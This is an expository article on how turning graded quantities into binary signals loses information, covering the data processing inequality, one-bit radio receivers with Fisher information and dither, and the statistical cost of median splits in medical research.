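# Information loss when graded internal states are turned into binary signals

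## What the data processing inequality says

Many systems hold a graded quantity but output a signal with only two values. An electronic comparator converts a voltage to a 0 or a 1. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane varies smoothly, but the cell either fires or stays silent. People in a vision experiment answer yes or no when asked whether they saw a flash, however unsure they were. A language model can answer a question about its own workings in one word, although it computes that word from thousands of graded numbers. A system's state is the internal condition that someone wants to know. A readout is any signal, report or measurement taken from the system as evidence about its state. To binarise a graded quantity is to replace it with one of two values, usually according to whether it exceeds a threshold.

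Binarising a graded state usually loses information, but how much can be measured only once we specify the readout's target. The target is what the readout should inform us about, which may be the whole state, one feature of it, or something outside the system on which the state depends. The same yes or no can preserve everything about one target and nothing about another. Information theory measures these losses in bits, and a theorem called the data processing inequality limits every readout. Informally, no processing of a state can produce a readout with more information about a target than the state already had.

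### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. The more possibilities there are, and the more evenly matched they are, the more uncertainty the selection removes. His measure of that uncertainty is entropy. For a variable X whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

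and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and four equally likely values have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since one can nearly always guess the outcome, and a certainty has none. Among variables with n possible values, entropy is greatest when all n are equally likely, and it is then log₂ n. So a signal with two values never has more than 1 bit of entropy, whatever produced it.

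*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* requires that when a choice is split into two successive choices, the total entropy equals the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second. This property of the formula makes later calculations easy. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.46 bits. One can make the same choice by tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and then, half the time, choosing between the two remaining options at odds of two to one (0.92 bits). The total is 1 + 0.92/2 = 1.46 bits.

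The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The mutual information between X and Y is zero when the two variables are independent. Y carries as much information about X as X does about Y, and this amount cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

Learning something never increases uncertainty on average, but a particular observation can. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) give a small example in the textbook *Information Theory*, which can be put in terms of coins. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if either lands heads. The bell rings with probability 3/4, so an observer starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it. If the observer learns that the first coin landed tails, the uncertainty rises to one bit, because the bell now depends only on the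 second coin. If the first coin landed heads, no uncertainty remains. The average is half a bit, so the first coin carries about 0.31 bits about the bell, even though it leaves the observer less certain half the time. The same can happen with any readout, because its information in bits is an average over many occasions and doesn't guarantee that a single reading will reduce uncertainty.

### The theorem and its proof

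The theorem applies when the target X, the state Y and the readout Z form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, which means that Z depends on X only through Y. Someone who already knew Y exactly would then learn nothing more about X from Z. In an old-fashioned room thermostat, for example, the air temperature (X) bends a metal strip (Y), and the bend opens or closes a switch (Z). The temperature affects the switch only through the strip. A loose contact might make the switch unreliable, but the chain would still hold as long as the unreliability had nothing to do with the temperature.

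The arrows describe probabilities and need not point from cause to effect. Polyanskiy and Wu list X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X as equivalent, since both mean that X and Z are independent given Y.

The data processing inequality is then:

if X → Y → Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information. Under this rule, the information that two variables jointly carry about X is what one of them carries, plus what the other adds for someone who already has the first. The order does not matter, so there are two ways to write the same total:

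I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Because X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, Z adds nothing once Y is in hand, and I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

This also gives the exact size of the loss in bits, I(X;Y|Z), which is the information about the target X that someone who has the readout Z would still gain by looking at the state Y. The loss is always defined relative to a particular X.

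Early in the history of information theory, Shannon noted in an appendix that no operation on a received signal, even one with random elements, increases the rate at which it conveys information about the transmitted signal. Applying the inequality repeatedly to a longer chain of signals shows that the first and last cannot share more information than any two adjacent signals do.

Polyanskiy and Wu also describe stronger versions of the inequality for noisy links. If a link randomly flips a binary signal one time in ten, the output keeps at most (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 64%, of the information the signal carried about any target. A noiseless threshold, by contrast, can keep all of the information about one target while destroying all of the information about another.

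### When nothing is lost

Equality holds exactly when I(X;Y|Z) is zero. In that case X → Z → Y is also a Markov chain, which means the state adds no information about the target once the readout is known. Statisticians call such a readout sufficient for the target. R. A. Fisher introduced the concept in the 1920s and Jerzy Neyman refined it in the 1930s, according to the reference page *Sufficient Statistics*.

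The standard illustration is a coin of unknown bias. The number of heads in ten tosses is sufficient for estimating the bias, even though the count has only 11 possible values and the full sequence has 1,024. Polyanskiy and Wu explain that anyone who has a sufficient summary could simulate the original data from it without knowing the quantity being estimated. Here that means placing the right number of heads at random among the ten tosses. The simulated sequence would be as good as the real one for estimating the bias, so the real order adds no information about it. But the count is not sufficient for the result of the third toss, which it usually doesn't determine.

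A description of a readout as "lossless" is incomplete unless it names the target the information is about. Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations for Classification*, measure the loss of a simplified representation by the same conditional mutual information, with a class label as the target. They point out that when a problem has symmetries, even heavy simplification can lose no information about the label. If turning a picture on its side never changes the probabilities of its possible labels, then a description that omits the orientation can still hold all the picture's information about the label. They also show that sufficiency, which requires keeping all the information about the label, is stricter than most classifiers need, because a summary can lose some of that information and still support equally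 good guesses.

### A state with four values

Suppose a state is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and its readout is "low" for 1 and 2 and "high" for 3 and 4.

| Target | Bits in the state | Bits in the binary signal | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it above 2? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it odd? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The state has four equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The signal "low" narrows the state to 1 or 2, and "high" narrows it to 3 or 4. Either way 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the signal carries 1 bit about the exact value and loses the other. How much is lost depends on the question. The signal is enough to tell whether the state is above 2, so no information about that is lost. But it gives no information about whether the state is odd, because "low" and "high" each leave one odd and one even value, equally likely.

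Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, generalized this accounting to deterministic systems, whose output is a fixed function of the input. They split the total information loss into a part that is relevant to a chosen target and a part that is irrelevant to it. In the four-value example, the total loss is 1 bit. All of it is irrelevant if the target is whether the value is above 2, and all of it is relevant if the target is whether the value is odd. Geiger and Kubin used this split to explain why signal processing is useful even though it cannot add information. Good processing discards information that is irrelevant to the target, so they describe signal enhancement as maximizing the irrelevant loss while keeping the relevant loss below some limit.

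The numbers in the table also depend on where the cut falls. Moving the cut to between 1 and 2 makes the signal "low" a quarter of the time and "high" otherwise, so it carries 0.81 bits about the exact value. It carries 0.31 bits about whether the state is above 2 and 0.31 bits about whether it is odd, which is only part of the information needed to answer either question.

They also depend on how often each value occurs. If the cut stays in the middle but 1 and 4 each occur 40% of the time and 2 and 3 each occur 10%, a "low" probably means 1, which is odd, and a "high" probably means 4, which is even. The signal now carries 0.28 bits about whether the value is odd, where it carried none before, even though the device is the same. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Memoryless Deterministic Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2016) makes the general point that the information a system loses depends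 on both the system and the signal that enters it.

Processing the values before the cut can preserve information about oddness that no processing after the cut could recover. If a device first rearranges the values in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and then cuts in the middle, its binary signal carries the full bit about oddness and nothing about size. Geiger and Kubin draw the same lesson for systems in series from a result showing that their losses add up. When a binary readout lacks the information someone wanted, the cause may be what happened before the threshold.

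### Why the exact value of a continuous state is out of reach

The four-value state contained only 2 bits of information, but a voltage, a concentration or a degree of confidence can in principle take any value in a range. Shannon noted that specifying such a quantity exactly requires infinitely many binary digits. A binary signal has at most 1 bit of entropy, so it carries at most 1 bit about anything and can never specify the exact state.

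Geiger and Kubin define information loss by measuring the input at a limited resolution, comparing the information available before and after the system, and then making the resolution finer without end. Suppose the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the threshold is at one half. At a resolution of 1/1,024, the state carries 10 bits, of which the threshold passes 1 and loses 9. At a resolution about a thousand times finer, the state carries 20 bits, and the threshold still passes 1. As the resolution becomes finer, the loss grows without limit, and its share of the total approaches 100%.

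The conclusion does not depend on these details. Geiger and Kubin (2013) prove in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* that the loss is infinite whenever the input is continuously distributed and at least one output value has positive probability. Any threshold applied to a continuously distributed input meets this condition, because it has only two possible outputs and at least one of them must have positive probability.

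Infinite information loss does not distinguish a good instrument from a bad one. A converter with 65,536 levels meets the same condition, and its relative information loss is also 100%, although it may record a voltage more finely than anyone needs. Geiger and Kubin note that a finer quantizer (a device that rounds its input to a fixed set of levels) does no better than a coarse one on relative information loss, even though its average squared error is smaller.

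They contrast the quantizer with a rectifier, which removes the sign of its input and keeps the size. If positive and negative inputs are equally likely at every size, a rectifier loses exactly 1 bit. A threshold at zero keeps the sign, which is 1 bit, and loses the size, which carries infinitely many bits. The rectifier therefore loses far less information in total, but if the target is the sign, it loses all the relevant information and the threshold loses none.

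Choosing a target also makes the loss finite again. Geiger and Kubin show that the relevant loss can never exceed the entropy of the target. If the target is a yes-or-no question, a readout can lose at most 1 bit about it, even if it loses an infinite amount of information about the exact state. Their later paper gives the practical case of a noisy binary data signal. A well-placed quantizer can pass on much of the data while destroying an infinite amount of information about the noise. They therefore argue that the input's distribution alone is not enough to design a quantizer that preserves the relevant information, because one also has to know which part of the input matters.

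### One threshold and a binary code

Enough two-state devices can together record a quantity as finely as one likes, so the information loss does not come from having only two symbols. Shannon observed that one device with two stable positions stores 1 bit and that N such devices store N bits, because together they have 2ᴺ possible positions.

Successive halving can locate a graded state through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. Suppose the state is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is above 0.5, below 0.75, above 0.625 and above 0.6875. These four comparisons place it between 0.6875 and 0.75. Written as 1 for above and 0 for below, they give 1011, the first four binary digits of 0.7. Ten comparisons narrow the interval to about a thousandth of the scale, and twenty to about a millionth. Each comparison is as crude as a single threshold signal, so the precision comes from combining them.

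In a system without noise, repeating a question adds no information. Asking ten times whether the state is above 0.5 gives the same answer ten times, and the total stays at 1 bit. How much a new question adds depends on the ones already asked, and two readouts that each carry no information about a target can determine it together. In the earlier example of a state with four equally likely values, the answer to "Is it above 2?" carries no information about whether the state is odd. Neither does the answer to "Is it either 1 or 4?", since one of those values is odd and the other even. Together, though, the two answers identify the value, and so show whether it is odd.

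Using more symbols does not eliminate the loss. The digit wheel of a desk calculator, Shannon's example of a device with ten positions, stores about 3⅓ bits, and a report on a five-point scale carries at most about 2.3 bits. Both exceed the 1-bit limit of a yes-or-no signal, but neither can specify the exact value of a continuous state. The loss comes from having few bits, and a single yes or no is the smallest case.

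One can also translate a shortage of bits into a rate of mistakes. Fano's inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu derive from data processing, implies that anyone who tries to name which of M equally likely values occurred, on the basis of a readout with I bits about it, errs with probability at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 values and a 1-bit readout, the error rate is at least 80%. With 5 bits it is at least 40%, and with 10 bits the bound rules nothing out, because 10 bits are enough to identify the value exactly. The bound is loose for a single binary signal, which can lead to at most two different guesses, so the true error rate is at least 99.8%. However, the bound applies to any readout and requires only the number of bits.

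Shannon thought that, in practice, a continuous quantity needs to be transmitted only to within some tolerance. After explaining that a noisy channel can never transmit such a quantity exactly, he wrote, "This, however, evades the real issue." A tolerance is another way of stating a target, and a finite number of bits is usually enough to meet it.

### What the theorem assumes and what it omits

The data processing inequality assumes a Markov chain X → Y → Z, in which the readout Z depends on the target X only through the state Y. In real systems, this is an empirical claim that can be false. Suppose a nurse tries to learn a patient's temperature by asking whether the patient feels feverish. The target is the temperature, the state is the feeling, and the readout is the answer. If the patient has just looked at a thermometer, her answer may carry far more information about her temperature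 than her feeling does. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the answer now also depends on the temperature through the thermometer reading, so X → Y → Z no longer holds.

In lecture notes for an information theory course at Duke University, Yao Xie uses two coins to show that the inequality can fail without this condition. Someone tosses two fair coins independently and announces the number of heads. The first coin is the target, the second coin is the state, and the announced number is the readout. The state carries no information about the target, but the readout carries half a bit, because half the time the number is 0 or 2, which reveals how the first coin landed. So I(X;Z) is greater than I(X;Y), which would be impossible if the three variables formed the chain.

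The inequality can be used to test whether a readout has a source other than the state. If the readout carries more information about a target than the state could have supplied, it must have another source. The test cannot rule out another source, because a readout can draw on one and still stay within that limit.

When the target is the state itself, the condition holds automatically, because someone who knows the state has nothing left to learn about it. The theorem then guarantees only that the readout carries no more bits about the state than the state has. It does not guarantee that the readout carries any, since even a signal that does not depend on the state satisfies the inequality.

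The theorem also gives no method for extracting information. Any one-to-one recoding can scramble a signal without changing its mutual information with everything else, so information can be fully present but hard to extract. The inequality is therefore not an argument against processing, which can make extraction easier. Geiger and Kubin include ease of retrieval among the aims of signal enhancement, and a recording may be unusable without a filter even though the filter adds no information.

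Finally, mutual information does not measure meaning or truth. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A warning lamp that should light when a tank is full can illustrate this, if full and not full are equally likely. If the lamp is wrong at random one time in ten, it carries 0.53 bits. If it is wrong at random half the time, it carries none. If it is wrong every time because someone wired it backwards, it carries one full bit, and anyone who knows about the wiring can use it as well as a correct lamp. A lamp that is stuck on carries no information, even if the tank is full 90% of the time and the lamp is therefore right 90% of the time.

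A faithful readout must keep the information about its stated target, depend on the state it is meant to report, and leave that state unchanged when reading it. The data processing inequality applies only to the first requirement, where it sets an upper limit on how much information the readout can keep. Whether a signal depends on the state it is meant to report is a question about how the system works, and usually takes an experiment to settle. The same is true of whether reading the state changes it. If asking a question changes the state, the answer may carry many bits about the new state and few about the original one.

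## A noisy voltage recorded only as positive or negative

A radio receiver turns incoming voltages into numbers, and finer resolution takes more power. *Bandlimited Communication With One-Bit Quantization and Oversampling* (2019) reports that each added bit multiplies a converter's power consumption by two to four. Engineers have therefore studied receivers that keep only the sign of the voltage. The converter is then a single comparator, which uses almost no power and produces less data. Mezghani, Nossek and Swindelhurst (2017), in *Low SNR Asymptotic Rates of Vector Channels with One-Bit Outputs*, calculate that 100 antennas with 10-bit converters, each taking a billion samples a second, would produce a trillion bits a second. One-bit converters would produce a tenth of that.

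This receiver is a convenient first case because, for normal noise, the information lost between state and readout can be calculated exactly. Suppose the target is a steady voltage θ. The state is the noisy voltage at any moment, which is θ plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The readout is positive if the noisy voltage is above zero and negative otherwise. Since θ affects the sign only through the noisy voltage, the data processing inequality implies that the sign cannot carry more information about θ than the noisy voltage does.

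### What one sign is worth

The usual measure for this problem is Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probabilities of the possible readouts change when the target changes slightly. If p(z; θ) is the probability (or, for a continuous readout, the probability density) of readout z when the target is θ, then

J(θ) = E[(d/dθ ln p(z; θ))²],

where E is the average over readouts. Mutual information depends on how likely each value of the target was beforehand. Fisher information does not, because it concerns small differences around one particular value. It adds up over independent readings, and n of them allow an estimate of θ with a standard error of about 1/√(nJ). No unbiased method can do better.

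For a full reading y, the logarithm of the normal density has slope (y − θ)/σ² with respect to θ. The average square of this slope is σ²/σ⁴, so a full reading has J = 1/σ².

For a sign, let p be the probability of a positive, which is Φ(θ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Let p′ be the rate at which p changes with θ. The slope of the log probability is p′/p for a positive sign and −p′/(1 − p) for a negative one. Squaring each and weighting it by its probability gives

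J = p′²/p + p′²/(1 − p) = p′² / [p(1 − p)].

When θ is at the threshold, p is 1/2 and p′ is 1/(σ√(2π)), the height of the normal curve at its peak. So

J = [1/(2πσ²)] / (1/4) = 2/(πσ²).

Each sign carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a full reading. To make up for the loss, a weak signal needs π/2 times as much power, an increase of about 57%, or 1.96 decibels. The same factor appears when medical researchers sort patients into high and low groups.

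The missing 36% of the information was in the sizes of the readings. A reading of 2σ is much stronger evidence for a high θ than a reading of 0.1σ, but both are recorded as positive. No other yes-or-no question about a single reading would preserve more information. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that 2/(πσ²) is the most Fisher information that any one-bit message about a normally distributed reading can contain.

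The factor depends on the shape of the noise. For Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, the same formula gives no loss when θ is at the threshold. This is because the evidence a reading gives about small changes in θ depends only on which side of θ the reading falls, and the sign records which side that is.

Fisher information also distinguishes coarse converters from fine ones, unlike the total information loss in the previous section. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) shows that the Fisher information a converter loses is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its number of levels. This approximation works from about 4 bits upward, where each extra bit cuts the loss to about a quarter.

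### Recovering the voltage from many signs

If the true value is 0.3σ, about 62% of the signs are positive, because Φ(0.3) is 0.618. Someone who knows σ can work backward from the proportion of positive signs by finding the corresponding point on the normal curve. If 618 signs out of 1,000 are positive, the estimate is 0.3σ. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15. A count of 603 would give an estimate of 0.26σ, and a count of 633 would give 0.34σ. The standard error is therefore about 0.040σ, compared with 0.032σ for the average of 1,000 full readings. About 1,620 signs would be needed to match the precision of the 1,000 full readings.

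Each reading is only positive or negative, but the proportion of positive readings rises smoothly with the voltage, so it can be used to estimate the voltage. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how far the voltage is from the threshold.

| True value | Positive signs | Fisher information, relative to a full reading | Signs needed to replace one full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
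| 0.3σ | 62% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 1σ | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3σ | 99.87% | 1.5% | 69 |

When the voltage is 3σ above the threshold, nearly every sign is positive, and the estimate depends on the few negatives. A run of 1,000 signs contains between one and two negatives on average, and about a quarter of such runs contain none. A run with no negatives shows that the voltage is well above the threshold, but puts no limit on how far above it could be.

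The remedy is to move the threshold. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, prove that a single adjustment is enough when there are many readings. The receiver uses a small share of the signs to make a rough estimate, moves the threshold there, and takes the remaining signs at the new setting. Wherever the voltage lies, the receiver then needs only about π/2 times as many readings as it would if each were recorded in full. A receiver can also adjust after every reading, raising the threshold slightly after a positive sign and lowering it slightly after a negative one. Kipnis and Duchi also show that if every threshold is fixed in advance, no method achieves the π/2 factor across a whole range of voltages, so some adjustment is necessary.

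Their guarantee is for very large samples, and in practice the method can still fail if the first guess is poor. In their simulation, the first stage used about √n of the n readings, which is 31 out of 1,000, and the voltages lay within 1.64σ of zero. If a voltage were 3σ above zero, all 31 signs would be positive 96% of the time, and a proportion of 100% can't be converted into a rough estimate. Lau and Scarlett (2026), in *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, solve this by first narrowing the range of possible values with repeated comparisons. The number of readings this search requires grows only with the logarithm of the range. If all the thresholds are fixed in advance, the total number of readings must grow in proportion to the range.

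With a single fixed threshold, inverting the normal curve also requires knowing σ, because the proportion of positive signs depends only on the ratio θ/σ. A proportion of 62% could come from 0.3 volts with 1 volt of noise or from 0.03 volts with 0.1 volts of noise. Signs taken at two different thresholds can separate the two quantities if the noise is normal, but the inversion fails if the shape of the noise is unknown. Lau and Scarlett built an estimator that needs only bounds on the mean and the spread, not the shape. When the spread is bounded only through the variance, their estimator needs more readings than a method that uses full readings, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of σ/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They prove that no one-bit method can avoid this factor. The modest factor of π/2 therefore applies when the form of the noise is known, and one-bit methods can need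 more readings when it is not.

If the threshold is also uncertain, the signs of a steady voltage give only the distance between the voltage and the threshold. A varying test signal can help separate the two. *Performance Analysis for Channel Estimation with 1-bit ADC and Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2017) gives a condition under which, for weak signals, having to estimate the threshold as well does not reduce accuracy.

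### Why noise is needed

Without noise, steady voltages of 0.3 volts and 3 volts both give a positive sign every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't help tell them apart. Noise makes the sign vary, and it varies more when the voltage is close to the threshold. The frequency of positive signs therefore depends on the voltage's distance from the threshold, and an observer can measure that frequency by counting.

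More noise can therefore improve the readout. If a voltage is three standard deviations from the threshold, doubling the noise brings it to 1.5 standard deviations, and the Fisher information in each sign becomes more than four times as large. For a voltage θ, the best noise standard deviation is about 0.63θ, and noise beyond that reduces the information in the sign. Added noise always reduces the information in the full voltage readings, but it also changes which part of that information passes through the threshold, so the improvement is compatible with the data processing inequality.

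Engineers add noise deliberately for this purpose and call it dither. *Linear Regression from 1-bit Quantized Data* (Hill and Slawski, 2026) uses a form of dither that makes the inversion unnecessary. Suppose a voltage is known to lie between −1 and +1 volts. The device adds a random amount, drawn evenly from that same range, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. A voltage of 0.5 is three quarters of the way up the range, so the output is +1 three quarters of the time, and its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The average output equals the input for every voltage in the range. For an input of 0.5 volts, the standard error after 1,000 signs is about 0.027 volts. The range has to be known, though, because any voltage above it always produces +1.

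*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan, 2026) points out that dither also differs from ordinary noise because the designer chooses how to generate it and can record every value. Adding a known amount to the voltage is equivalent to lowering the threshold by the same amount, so each sign shows whether the original voltage is above or below a different known level. For a noiseless voltage of 0.5 volts, 1,000 such comparisons leave an interval about 0.004 volts wide on average. The error is now inversely proportional to the number of signs, rather than to its square root as before. Successive halving, described in the previous section, reduces the error even faster because it uses the previous answers to choose each level.

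The same principle applies to signals with many components. In one-bit compressed sensing, a computer tries to reconstruct a long list of numbers, most of them zero or nearly zero, from the signs of many weighted sums of them. Doubling every number leaves every sign unchanged, so without dither, the signs can reveal the numbers' relative sizes but not their overall scale. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) shows that random dither makes the scale recoverable.

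Chen and colleagues prove that, with or without dither, some pairs of clearly different lists produce exactly the same signs when the remaining numbers are only nearly zero. Halving the worst-case error therefore takes roughly eight times as many signs, compared with about twice as many when the remaining numbers are exactly zero and there is no dither.

### How much of a message gets through

A communications receiver instead has to recover a message, which the sender encodes by choosing a new voltage for each sample. The relevant measure is capacity, the highest rate at which a suitable code can send information with errors as rare as one likes. It equals the largest mutual information between the sent and received signals that the sender can achieve with the available power.

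Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the average signal power divided by σ². With full readings, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits per sample. With a threshold at zero, it is

1 − H(Φ(√SNR)),

where H(p) is the entropy of a binary variable with probability p. The sender achieves this by choosing between two equal and opposite voltages with equal probability.

| SNR | Full readings (bits per sample) | Signs only (bits per sample) | Share kept |
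|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0072 | 0.0046 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.99 | 57% |
| 100 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 30% |

The factor 2/π reappears for weak signals centred on the threshold, because their mutual information is proportional to the Fisher information there. As the signal gets stronger, the information in the sign reaches its maximum of 1 bit per sample, while the capacity of full readings keeps growing.

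For strong signals, the information lost also depends heavily on what is being inferred. The sign of a steady voltage at 3σ has only 1.5% of the Fisher information of a full reading, so it is almost useless for measuring the exact voltage. But if a sender chooses between +3σ and −3σ with equal probability, the sign carries 0.985 of the 1 bit in that choice. Noise rarely flips the sign of a voltage this far from the threshold, so the sign reliably distinguishes the two voltages but is insensitive to small changes in either one.

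Mezghani and colleagues show that the power penalty for weak signals is still π/2 for practically all channels with many receiving antennas, where each output mixes several transmitted signals. If the receiver has a description of how the channel mixes the signals, having π/2 times as many one-bit outputs can compensate for the penalty. Mezghani and Nossek (2010), in *Analysis of 1-bit Output Noncoherent Fading Channels in the Low SNR Regime*, had found nearly the same penalty for a receiver without information about the channel's current state. But if the channel's effects on different outputs are completely uncorrelated, the information in the signs vanishes in their weak-signal approximation, because such a receiver depends on relations between outputs and cannot use the size of any single one.

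### What faster sampling recovers

Exact samples taken 2W times a second (the Nyquist rate) fully determine a waveform with no frequencies above W hertz, so taking them faster adds no information. The sign of the waveform jumps between two values, and samples at the Nyquist rate do not show exactly when each jump occurred. Faster sampling locates the jumps more precisely, which partly makes up for the lost precision in voltage. Nerve cells can also convey graded quantities through the timing of their spikes.

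Without noise, the gain from faster sampling can be large. Bender, Dörpinghaus and Fettweis (2016), in *On the Achievable Rate of Bandlimited Continuous-Time AWGN Channels*, cite a result by Shamai that sampling at n times the Nyquist rate allows at least log₂(n + 1) bits per Nyquist interval. This lower bound is 1 bit at the Nyquist rate, 2 bits at three times that rate and 3 bits at seven times.

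When noise is strong, the gain is smaller. Koch and Lapidoth (2010), in *Increased Capacity per Unit-Cost by Oversampling*, prove that doubling the sampling rate raises the surviving share of weak-signal capacity from 0.637 to at least 0.747, which recovers about 30% of the loss. They compare this with an eight-level converter sampling at the ordinary rate, which keeps at least 95%. In strong noise, two extra bits of resolution therefore recover much more of the loss than a doubled sampling rate is known to.

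### How an asymmetric threshold removes the weak-signal loss

For decades, engineers used the rule of thumb that recording only the sign of a noisy voltage loses 2 decibels at low power. *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better* (Koch and Lapidoth, 2012) showed that the loss comes from placing the threshold at zero, and that a different threshold with a matching signal can avoid it entirely.

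In their scheme the sender is silent most of the time and occasionally sends a tall pulse. The receiver sets its threshold a little below the height of the pulse, so noise alone almost never crosses it and a pulse almost always does. The timing of the pulse carries the message. For example, a sender who places one pulse in any of 1,024 time slots conveys 10 bits. If the pulse is 8σ high and the threshold is at 5σ, noise crosses the threshold in at least one of the empty slots about 0.03% of the time, and the pulse fails to cross it about 0.13% of the time. The receiver therefore identifies the right slot about 99.8% of the time, although it records only whether each voltage was above the threshold.

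With more slots and taller pulses, this method approaches the same number of bits per unit of energy as a receiver with full readings. This is consistent with the 2/π limit on Fisher information, which concerns small changes around one voltage. The sender here uses only two widely separated voltages, so recording only the sign loses almost no information about which was sent.

The result has narrow practical value. As the average power falls towards zero, the pulses must become ever taller and rarer, and if the transmitter has a fixed limit on peak power relative to its average, the 2-decibel loss returns. The long silences between pulses also waste bandwidth. Even at the extremely low rate of 0.001 bits per second per hertz, Koch and Lapidoth calculate a gain of only about 0.1 decibels, and above 0.02 bits per second per hertz a threshold at zero is nearly optimal. Still, the result shows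 that the loss at a threshold depends on the signal as well as the device, and that a sender who knows the threshold can design the signal around it.

### How close many signs come to full readings

A steady voltage cannot adapt to the receiver in this way, but repeated readings have a similar effect. Recording only the sign of one reading loses an infinite amount of information about the exact noisy voltage, as any threshold does with a continuous state. Yet if the steady voltage θ is near the threshold, estimating it from 1,000 signs gives an error only about 25% larger than estimating it from 1,000 full readings. The signs therefore provide about a third of a bit (log₂ 1.25) less information about θ in total. This difference is still about a third of a bit after a million readings, and more readings can make the error as small as desired.

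This recovery works only if the voltage stays constant while independent noise varies around it, and the observer knows the noise distribution and the threshold. If the voltage drifts, the proportion of positive signs reflects a mixture of its values. Later signs cannot restore what the threshold discarded about the noisy voltage at a particular instant, because each comes from a new state with its own noise.

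## Patients sorted into high and low groups

Medical and psychological researchers often reduce a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, body mass index or a depression score, to one bit before analysing it, as a one-bit receiver does with a voltage. They choose a cut-point and compare the people above it with the people below it. Statisticians call this dichotomising, or a median split when the cut-point is the median, which makes the two groups equal in size. Here the state is a person's measured value, the readout is the label "high" or "low", and the target is usually an outcome the researcher wants to explain, such as survival.

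Researchers usually split a continuous measure into two groups for simplicity, according to *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006). Comparing two groups takes one familiar test, and the result is easy to present. Clinicians also use labels such as "hypertensive" and "obese" in daily practice. Some researchers believe that people really do fall into two types, or that their scale is too crude for finer distinctions. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 958 articles in three leading psychology journals and found that 110 split at least one continuous measure. Only about a fifth of those 110 gave any justification.

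### What a split costs

Suppose a blood measurement and a later symptom score are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4. The measurement then accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in symptoms. If a researcher replaces the measurement with a high or low label, the new correlation is 0.4 multiplied by the correlation between the label and the measurement itself. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, gave this multiplier as

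h / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the proportion of people above the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. At the median, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.798 and the correlation falls to 0.32. The label accounts for only 0.798², or 64%, as much variance as the measurement did. This is the same factor of 2/π that applies to the sign of a weak voltage.

| What the researcher splits | Correlation | Variance explained | Share of explained variance lost |
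|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 16% | 0% |
| One variable, at the median | 0.32 | 10% | 36% |
| One variable, 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.26 | 7% | 56% |
| One variable, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | 0.21 | 4% | 73% |
| Both variables, at their medians | 0.26 | 7% | 57% |

Cohen noted that researchers often cut one standard deviation from the mean to isolate "clear-cut" cases. Such a cut puts 84% of people in one group and ignores all the differences among them, so it loses more information than a median split.

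Losing explained variance makes a correlation harder to detect, much as losing patients does. In an example from MacCallum and colleagues, a study of 50 people has an 84% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. After a median split the chance is 63%, the same as the original measurement would give with 32 people. The split has the same effect as discarding 18 of the 50 people, or 36%. Cohen also calculated how many extra people would be needed to make up the loss. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes 84 people with the full measurement and 133 with a median split.

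Splitting both variables at their medians lowers a correlation of 0.4 to (2/π) × arcsin(0.4), or 0.26. Someone above the median on one variable is above the median on the other 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Cohen applied the 0.798 multiplier twice, which gives almost the same answer here, but MacCallum and colleagues pointed out that this is wrong in general. If two measures were perfectly correlated, everyone would fall into matching groups and the correlation would stay at 1, but Cohen's method would give 0.64.

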